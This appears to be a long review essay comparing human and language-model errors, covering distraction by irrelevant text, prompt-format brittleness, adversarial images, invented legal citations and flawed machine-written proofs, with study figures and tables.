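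*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviews several similar effects in surveys of people. People filling in a written questionnaire favour options near the top of the list, tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and answer differently when a question asks about "forbidding" something instead of "not allowing" it. People who are sure of their opinions are less easily swayed.

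Children can even answer a question that has no answer. Around 1980, researchers at an institute for mathematics teaching in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six pupils calculated an age from the two numbers. The usual explanation is that pupils learn an unspoken rule that every school problem has an answer and that they should use its numbers to find it. If so, the children were responding to a misleading hint about what the teacher wanted.

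Irrelevant material also impairs people on tasks other than arithmetic. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 experiment by Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer, who added interesting but irrelevant details to a lesson. Readers remembered less of the lesson's main ideas and did worse at applying them to new problems.

### School problems with new numbers or an extra sentence

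GSM8K is a collection of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems that developers long used to compare models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote versions with an added sentence that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Oliver has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

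The table gives the percentage of right answers for some of the 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took both kinds of drop as signs that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The drop from changing the numbers is weak evidence for this. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and found a statistically reliable change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of those eight. Pupils who understand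 a problem would presumably also make more mistakes with larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences they found would not be significant under a test that other researchers prefer, though they do not think the test matters much.

The drops from the irrelevant sentence are far too large to dismiss in this way, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them. The drops may have something in common with answers to the captain's age problem. A solver who assumes that every sentence in a problem is there for a reason will look for a use for the small kiwis. Some of the benchmark's added sentences encourage this. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A person might well leave the donated items out of the calculation, because mentioning them there would otherwise be odd.

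The hint that an added sentence is relevant does not excuse every error. In another problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview misread this and took 10% off the current prices. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave two of the models eight solved problems as examples, in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant sentence. These should have shown the models that an added sentence may not matter, but Llama 3 8B did no better and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse.

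*GSM-Symbolic* says one would not expect so much variation from a pupil with genuine mathematical understanding. But no children took the test, and the Grenoble pupils' answers make it risky to assume what an ordinary pupil would do.

These models are now two or more generations old, and easy distractions affect newer ones less. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the newer and larger models it tested ignored irrelevant facts in simple inferences. For example, they concluded that Tweety flies when told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, and they still did so when also told that Tweety is a sparrow.

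Irrelevant text can still lower models' accuracy on hard problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised scores overall but did not shrink the loss. Akimitsu concludes that "reasoning ability confers no protection". That is right in percentage points, since models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1% and models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%. But reasoning models had some protection when the loss is measured as a share of the problems they could otherwise solve, since they lost about 17% and the others lost about 31%.

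The models gave little sign of detecting the misleading passage. Akimitsu asked them in a separate conversation to rate each version's difficulty without solving it. They rated the versions with the passage as slightly easier, though the difference could be due to chance. The loss was also largest on the problems that a model had rated easiest. No economics students took the exam, so we don't know whether the same passages would have misled them.

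When a transformer produces a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured these weights in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on questions padded with useless details, such as how much a cat and a dog probably weigh. The model gave the padding much more attention when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This resembles distraction in a human reader, but the extra attention may not have caused the errors, since a model that had already made a mistake would also give the padding more attention.

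Written reasoning can lower accuracy when the text added to a prompt is false. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), switching on the reasoning mode of a Qwen model raised its accuracy by about nine points, whether or not the prompt contained irrelevant information. With misleading information, the gain shrank to two or three points, and a second model, Hunyuan, sometimes did worse with reasoning than without. Accepting a false statement in the prompt as true is a different failing from being distracted by an irrelevant detail, such as the size of a kiwi.

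### Formatting, and how much of the effect is scoring

Changes to a prompt's layout carry the least meaning. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a heading. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that these changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The same paper found that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a model's range of scores over several plausible formats instead of a single score.

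The 76-point spread is far larger than any human result, but it would be strong evidence of a difference in kind only if it measured what the models could do. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the spread comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks use a simple program that looks for an exact string, or that compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. If the right option is "B. Paris", the program may mark "It's Paris" wrong, so a model that writes "B" under one layout and "It's Paris" under another can get different scores with the same knowledge. A pupil who writes "Paris" in the margin of a machine-graded answer sheet loses the mark in the same way. When the researchers had a language model judge the answers instead, scores and rankings became much more stable across prompts.

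*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) adds that a model forced to pick from fixed options can give different answers than it gives freely. These findings mean that a spread measured with string matching is an upper limit on brittleness, but they don't show that better scoring would remove all of the 76 points.

Models remain somewhat sensitive to changes in wording. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models scored 6 to 10 points lower on paraphrased science questions, although some paraphrases turned wrong answers into right ones. *LANTERN* (2026) added typos to several benchmarks and found no general pattern. Phi-4's score fell by almost 10% on one benchmark, while some smaller models improved slightly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on a set of choices and found no reliable shift across 262 paraphrased prompts.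 Brittleness to rewording therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

Small changes may affect models' answers even more when a question has no right answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports that a model's personality profile can depend on whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers. In one study it cites, trivial changes made models switch answers more than 70% of the time.

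A few of the other alterations that the same review lists as "seemingly trivial" are not trivial. In a standard test of whether someone understands other people's beliefs, a character sees a closed container with a misleading label, and the question is what the character thinks is inside. One alteration makes the container transparent, so the character can see the contents and the right answer changes. A model that gives the old answer has not responded to a change in meaning, much like the models that answer "the mother" to an altered surgeon riddle. Counting this error together with sensitivity to punctuation confuses two opposite faults, reacting too little and reacting too much.

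### Survey questions reworded for models

Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether language models respond to changes in a survey question as people do. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and made 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a changed version. Some changes were of a kind that sways people, such as leading wording, reversed answer order or an added "don't know". Others were typos and scrambled letters ("Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser"), which the researchers expected people to ignore. A model that behaved like a person would shift its answers in the human direction after the first kind of change but not shift them after the second. Nine models answered each question 50 times. Six were versions of Llama 2, two were versions of GPT-3.5, and one was Solar, which another developer built on Llama 2.

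None of the nine models consistently changed its answers as people do. When the order of the answers changed, the three base Llama 2 models shifted in the same direction as people, but four of the six models with further training shifted the other way. The word "forbid" moved the base Llama 2 models strongly in the opposite direction from people. Typos affected all nine models in at least one case. Leading wording moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 5.5 points towards agreement, roughly as it would move a person's, but jumbling the letters inside words moved them 28.7 points the other way.

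The Llama 2 models trained on human preferences were less sensitive than the base models to changes that sway people, but more sensitive to typos. People are more easily swayed by wording when they are unsure, but in seven of the nine models, Tjuatja and colleagues found no link between how spread out a model's answers were and how much the wording changed them.

This is the most direct evidence that model brittleness and human suggestibility differ, but it includes little evidence about people. The researchers inferred what people would do from earlier surveys on other questions instead of testing people, and they compared only the direction of the change, not its size. The claim that people ignore scrambled letters comes from research on reading, which shows that people can make out the words, but not that their opinions stay the same when they have to puzzle over "aewolld" and "flnowolig".

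Some of the rewordings also change the question. One original asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and its partner asks whether voting is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid. Another pair asks about advertisers using facial recognition in one version and employers using it in the other. A thoughtful person could answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent. All nine models date from 2023, and each had to reply with a single letter, the format that *The Unsampled Truth* warns about.

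### The same changes for people and models

Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did surprisingly well when their instructions were irrelevant or misleading, presumably because the models were not using the instructions. They assumed that people would not do well under the same conditions. In 2023, Webson, Pavlick and others tested people and found that this assumption was partly wrong, as Tjuatja and colleagues recount. People also ignored irrelevant instructions, guessed what the task was and did it well. But people faithfully followed misleading instructions, which had a clear meaning, while the models did not.

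*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a similar difference in moral judgment. People and models gave nearly identical ratings of how moral various actions were when they rated the original descriptions, which may have been in the models' training data. The researchers then changed a few words in each description to give it a different meaning. People's ratings of the new versions had a correlation of only 0.54 with their ratings of the originals, while the ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed much less. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on the results of psychological experiments, did no better than the ordinary Llama 3.1.

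In Studdiford and Lupyan's study of everyday scenarios, by contrast, small changes in wording affected people's accuracy. People and models answered the same questions, many of which differed from one another by a single word. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. Yet people were right 64% of the time about distant places like cities and 58% about nearby objects like paintings, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers suggest that a painting makes people think of a room, where they rarely think in compass directions.

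Accuracy also depends on whether a question asks people to infer the situation from the outcome or predict the outcome from the situation. People can work out where Ali must be standing when told that he pushes a wagon and it moves, but they wrongly predict what will happen when told that he is sitting in the wagon and pushes on it. Models made the same mistake. Across all question types, the scores of gemma-4-12b, the model most like people, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, but the match on individual questions was only moderate.

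Studdiford and Lupyan also located neurons in the models that responded mainly to particular content, such as a painting or a city, and others that responded to the abstract structure of the situation. Interfering with the content neurons reduced the resemblance between the models' answers and people's more than interfering with the structure neurons did. They conclude that models err like people because both match patterns. This is decent evidence about the models, but the claim about people remains an inference, since a different process could produce the same mistakes and researchers can't switch off participants' neurons to check. The claim does fit an earlier study by Lupyan, in which people who could state the rule for even numbers still sometimes mistook 798 for an odd number.

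Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 families of four easy questions. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. They put each question to 18 models six times, and from these runs estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single questions correctly and would get all 16 right for an estimated 92.4% of families. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63%.

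People did not have to meet the demanding standard of sixteen correct answers in a row. They saw only the original question in each family and got 90.8% right. If someone kept up that rate on the other three versions and their errors were independent, they would get all four right only 68% of the time. The selection of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only originals that at least three of four people had solved, and only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Before the filter for human success was applied, people scored 80.3%.

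When one of the 12 best models failed somewhere in a family, it usually failed on just one version and solved the other three every time. Different models tended to fail on the same version, so the failures don't look like random carelessness. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on one version, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced only 11 failures. Something about that version is hard for models in general. We can't tell whether it is also hard for people, because the study didn't test people on it.

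Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so what was hard for one tended to be easy for the other. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills.

### Altered images

Researchers have controlled the human side of the comparison best in the study of pictures. They work with adversarial images, which someone has altered on purpose to fool a network. The simplest method starts with a photograph x and its correct label y. It calculates, for every pixel, whether making that pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error L, and then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

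x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

In a well-known example from 2014, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After an alteration that people could not see, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. The change to each pixel was tiny, but all the changes pushed the network's output in the same direction.

Small image changes designed to fool neural networks can also mislead people when they can't look for as long as they like. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool a group of networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut off further processing. People had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the researchers turned the same alteration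 upside down before adding it, which leaves just as much noise in the picture but no longer lines it up with the pixels it was designed to alter. This control rules out the explanation that the extra mistakes came only from noise making a brief glimpse harder.

The alterations were larger than those needed to make a network err, but they affected people much less. In 2023, some of the same researchers, led by Vijay Veerabadran, used fainter alterations and removed the time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of a picture and said which looked more like, say, a cat, even if neither showed one. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. People therefore have some sensitivity to the features that mislead networks, but only enough to bias a guess slightly, not to make them mistake a panda for a gibbon.

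Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested in 2019 whether people could predict how a neural network would label pictures. Some of the pictures were patterns that look like television static or abstract art, which networks confidently label as ordinary objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Firestone's rules for fair comparison call for such a forced choice, but it also makes the task easy. For example, a pattern with yellow and black stripes looks more like a school bus than like most random alternatives. Marin Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2020, ran five more experiments and found much weaker agreement between people and networks, which depended on the choice of pictures and alternatives. They found no agreement for pictures made by some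 methods.

All of these experiments concern vision networks, which sort pictures into categories and have no language. Comparing a harmful change with an equally large harmless one is also useful for text, but few studies of prompts do it. The specific findings carry over less well, because text has no equivalent of making a pixel 1% brighter, and a reader could see any change. Researchers have computed strings of text that make chat models misbehave. Many of these strings look like gibberish and convey nothing to a person, and no experiment like Elsayed's shows that they influence people in the same direction.

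Many current models accept images as well as text, and small changes to images still cause them to make mistakes. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. Models often miscounted by one or missed a partly hidden object, such as a key in a bunch. More reasoning did little to help. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its reliability by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. A person who miscounts the keys can look again and count more slowly, but a model that reasons for longer may still lack the details it failed to pick up from the image.

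## Errors in published work: invented citations and flawed proofs

Unlike laboratory experiments, published work has no answer key, so a mistake is found only if somebody looks for it. This makes it hard to say whether people or models make more mistakes. Citations and mathematical proofs offer the best chance of comparing the two, because readers can look up a source and a computer can now check a proof.

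### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by a model, typically nonexistent cases. It held 129 decisions in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. A year later, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the number was 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who had no lawyer.

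The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, lawyers at a New York firm used ChatGPT to research their response to an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. The response cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the firm's two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated these too, and they contained more false citations. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge named on an invented opinion. He punished them more for failing to check the citations and then defending them than for the original mistake.

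Experienced lawyers still cite invented cases. The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

Charlotin's count of new cases has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He credits the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions, since he relies partly on referrals and searches. Lawyers may also have become more careful, which would lower the count even if models invented as much as before.

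The database can't give an error rate. It includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, so it misses false citations that no one noticed. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of filings prepared with a model, which no one knows.

The origin of a false citation can be uncertain. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but denied using generative AI to write the section that cited them. The court did not settle the question. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a different tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

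### Invented references in reports and papers

Consulting firms have published some of the worst examples. In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined an October 2025 KPMG report on AI agents and found that only five of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* puts the number of fake titles at 40. The report also described uses of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed the claims, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, which suggests that careless use of AI search may be to blame. But AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG's staff used or how much of the work it did.

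"Forty of 45" probably covers faults of different severity, since a reference with a false title may still lead to a real web page. The figure also comes from a single report that attracted an investigation. AB magazine mentions another report, recalled by EY Canada in May 2026, in which an investigation found that up to 60% of the references were hallucinated. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records four more reports with fabricated citations. In a Deloitte report for the Australian government, an academic noticed a book he had never heard of, whose title was outside its supposed author's field. He told the Associated Press that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret", as Fortune (2025) reports. Investigators have little reason to publicise reports whose references are all in order, so these cases don't show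 how reliable the average consulting report is.

GPTZero's check of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, is more useful because it covered every accepted paper. In January 2026 the company reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting, or about 1% of papers. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of invented references was probably below one in a thousand. This count includes only references that the authors and reviewers had not caught.

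*Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT* (2023), by William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder, measured how often models invent references before anyone checks them. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, such as a wrong date or page number. Both models are long out of date, and they had no search tool, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

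Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested commercial tools of this kind and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the tools' answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it, so the figure includes misread cases as well as invented ones.

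### How people get sources wrong

People rarely invent a source, but they often get its details wrong. Elizabeth Wager and Philippa Middleton's *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (2008) reviewed dozens of surveys of medical journals. In the median survey, 38% of references contained some error, often a small one such as a misspelt name.

A more serious fault is to cite a real source for a claim it does not support. Studies measure this by having a checker read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 citations, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025). They found that 16.9% of the citations were inaccurate, about half of them with major errors. The rate had not improved noticeably over the years.

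One reason may be that people cite works they have not read. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper and found misprints in 196. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Scientists who made their own mistakes would seldom arrive at the same wrong number, so most must have copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of those who cited the paper had read it. That estimate goes a little too far, because a person can read a paper and still copy the reference to save typing.

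The publisher Elsevier used a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format their references. Anne-Wil Harzing recounts that nearly 400 publications had cited it by 2017, apparently because authors had left the example in by accident. Citations of nonexistent sources are therefore older than language models, although these came from carelessness with a template rather than from inventing a plausible title.

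Misreading a source can do as much damage. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* describes a 2025 history book whose author mistook a passage in a court ruling for a direct quotation from a biochemist. New York University Press withdrew the book and destroyed its stock.

### Why these rates are hard to compare

| What the researchers checked | What they counted as an error | Share |
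|---|---|---|
| References in medical journals | Any wrong detail | 38% (median survey) |
| Citations in medical journals | The source does not support the claim | 16.9% |
| References written by GPT-4 in 2023 | The source does not exist | 18% |
| Answers from legal research tools | The answer is false or its source does not support it | 17–33% |
| Papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | At least one invented reference | about 1% |

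The similar figures of 16.9% for people and 18% for GPT-4 measure different failures. GPT-4's 24% rate of wrong details may be no worse than the human figure, which includes trivial slips, but it cited nonexistent sources far more often than any ordinary author. Each row also uses a different unit, and a paper with 50 references has 50 chances to contain a bad one.

The comparison is also difficult because people contributed to the published "model errors". A model wrote the false case in *Mata*, and two lawyers filed it without looking it up. The human figures describe articles that had already been edited and peer reviewed. A fair comparison would give people and models the same question, library and time, and count mistakes before anyone corrected them. It would also have to account for how serious each mistake is. A nonexistent source is embarrassing, but one search is often enough to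 expose it. A misread source will pass that search, so it may mislead more readers for longer, and counts based on quick checks will miss it.

As models gain access to search, their mistakes seem to be becoming more like people's. The Decoder reports that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, invented far fewer titles and authors when it checked its references on the web, but it then misrepresented real papers. None of these figures can settle the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models hallucinate less than people.

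### Three withdrawals out of 722

Mathematics should be easier to check, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

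Three out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but that is not the model's error rate, because the three shared a single mistake and readers could have checked only a small part of the collection in a day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs by 10 October, which they call normal for research at the frontier. Counting these raises the figure to 2.4%. Whether a flawed proof is withdrawn or repaired depends on how easily someone can fix it, and the number of undiscovered flaws is unknown.

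The collection was also selective, covering fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Mathematicians similarly leave failed attempts out of their published papers, so neither record shows how often a first attempt fails.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had such code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) adds that the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems that have it does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for the manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves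 an impressive corollary but not the full conjecture, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more.

### Errors in human proofs

Human mathematicians publish flawed proofs too, and formal checking has started to show how many. In a mailing-list exchange with Paulson, a fellow specialist in proof-checking software, Manuel Eberl wrote that formalising any non-trivial handwritten proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. He considered this a slight exaggeration at most.

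In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a far larger check. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reports that the company's Gemini 4 model had translated 27,939 papers, most of them recent, into Lean. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) found that the records for 1,109 of them, about 4%, list a "refuted key result". One of these papers, on Bayesian learning, assumed that a certain quantity always reaches its minimum. The model gave a counterexample, a curve that falls towards zero forever without reaching it, and then repaired the theorems by adding the missing condition.

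That 4% is not an error rate either, because the model may have mistranslated a statement into Lean and then refuted the mistranslation. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation allows 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which makes the translated statement false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to check that the Lean statements match the papers. A paper without a flag may also have problems, since some of the Lean proofs assume well-known results without proving them.

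At least one author has confirmed a flaw. Zeilberger (2026) writes that the project found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in one of his papers, along with an easy fix. Peer reviewers had missed the error, probably because they believed the lemma, which is true, and read a little too quickly. This looks like the belief bias that people show with syllogisms.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed that all five were real. The sample is not representative, because he chose papers that interested him and had long doubted a calculation in his own. He also verified only the flags, so he did not count mistakes the AI missed. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI research.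 It flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021, and human experts agreed with 263 of the 316 flags they examined. Some authors in 2025 will have written with a model's help, so the rise is not evidence about people working alone.

### What checking can and cannot catch

The same checks catch mistakes by people and by models. Lean rejects a proof with a sign error whether a model or a professor wrote it, and a search of court records exposes an invented case no matter who cited it. Mathematicians have begun to check their own work this way. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can verify their own results.

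Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think this misses what makes mathematics reliable. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes credible when people read, criticise and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton argue that releasing hundreds of dense proofs at once overwhelms the limited attention this process depends on. They are right that posting a result does not ensure that anyone reads it. But peer review missed the flaw in Zeilberger's lemma, which a program later found. When a proof is written in Lean, readers can also let the computer check the logic and focus on whether the statement is the right one.

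That can still be a lot of reading. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fall outside the classification's infinite families.

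## Which errors are shared and which are peculiar to models

The seven kinds of error compared so far differ in how closely people and models match. The table applies the four tests to each.

| Error | Same inputs? | Like cause? | Like sign of doubt? | Same remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memories and invented facts | Mostly no: people add related words, models get rare facts wrong | Mostly no | Partly: both screen answers, but for different things | Partly: penalties for guessing, looking things up |
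| Made-up explanations | Often: both miss causes that people would not normally name | Probably: a borrowed theory of behaviour | Unclear | Partly: only a model can repeat the choice without the hint |
| Overconfidence | Depends on the subject | Unknown | Partly: confidence carries some information in both | Perhaps: considering why one may be wrong |
| Belief bias and riddles | Yes for syllogisms, less for cards and altered riddles | Unknown | Some, on simpler problems | More reasoning helps models; weak evidence in people |
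| Familiar problems in a new form | No in 2024; the best current models have closed the gap | Unclear | Hardly tested | Different: a hint for people, written steps for models |
| Small changes to a question | Yes for everyday scenarios, apparently not for typos | Possibly: matching familiar patterns | Weak in the models tested | Hardly compared |
| Errors in published work | Not comparable so far | Mostly no: people miscopy and misread, models also invent | Not measured | Yes: looking up sources, checking proofs by computer |

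No row has a clear yes in every column. Belief bias and made-up explanations come closest, and in both a plausible answer replaces the correct one. Model errors match human errors poorly when the model has little evidence to go on, as with a stranger's birthday, or when the input differs from its training text.

The column on causes has the most gaps. Song and colleagues trace human-like biases in models to human writing, the people who rate the models' answers during training, and the architecture. A transformer processes text in one direction, which can make the order of the material matter regardless of the training data. A bias that comes from the architecture may therefore resemble a human one without having a human origin.

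If the same remedy reduces errors in both people and models, that is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it may seem. Checks on finished work, such as looking up a citation, catch errors whatever process produced them. Remedies that change the process, such as extra time to think, provide better evidence about the cause, but researchers have seldom tried them on people and models in the same experiment.

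### Whether models fail where people expect

People can work around a system's errors if they know where to expect them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether model errors fall on the questions that people consider hard. They gave 32 models, released from 2020 to 2023, five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable. They scored each question's difficulty as the percentage of people whom others would expect to fail it.

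Within each kind of task, models did worse as the expected difficulty rose, but almost no level was easy enough for a model to be fully reliable. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and it still made mistakes on some very easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy questions. They were reasonably reliable only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking is simple.

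Zhou and colleagues also found that later models in these families avoided fewer questions and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. This was a loss for users, but the older models had not necessarily been more cautious, because much of their avoidance consisted of text that did not answer the question.

The study left out models that reason at length or use tools. In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by four models from 2024, including o1-preview, but these examples don't show how often the models fail. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, provide better evidence about newer models. They used 339 mathematics questions from the Korean college entrance examination, which has public data on the share of examinees who got each question wrong. This share predicted where the models failed, but only loosely. It accounted for 27% of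 the variation in the models' average accuracy from question to question when they answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first.

The strongest models make too few errors to leave much to predict. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the questions right and missed about two. Weaker models still miss easier questions, sometimes because they reason. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees got wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B got 11 right when it answered immediately but wrong after reasoning.

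Park and colleagues also say that two models with nearly the same score can fail in opposite places. Their main measure does not quite show this, because it compares how far reasoning closes the gap with examinees on hard questions and on easy ones. It identifies a model's improvements rather than its remaining mistakes.

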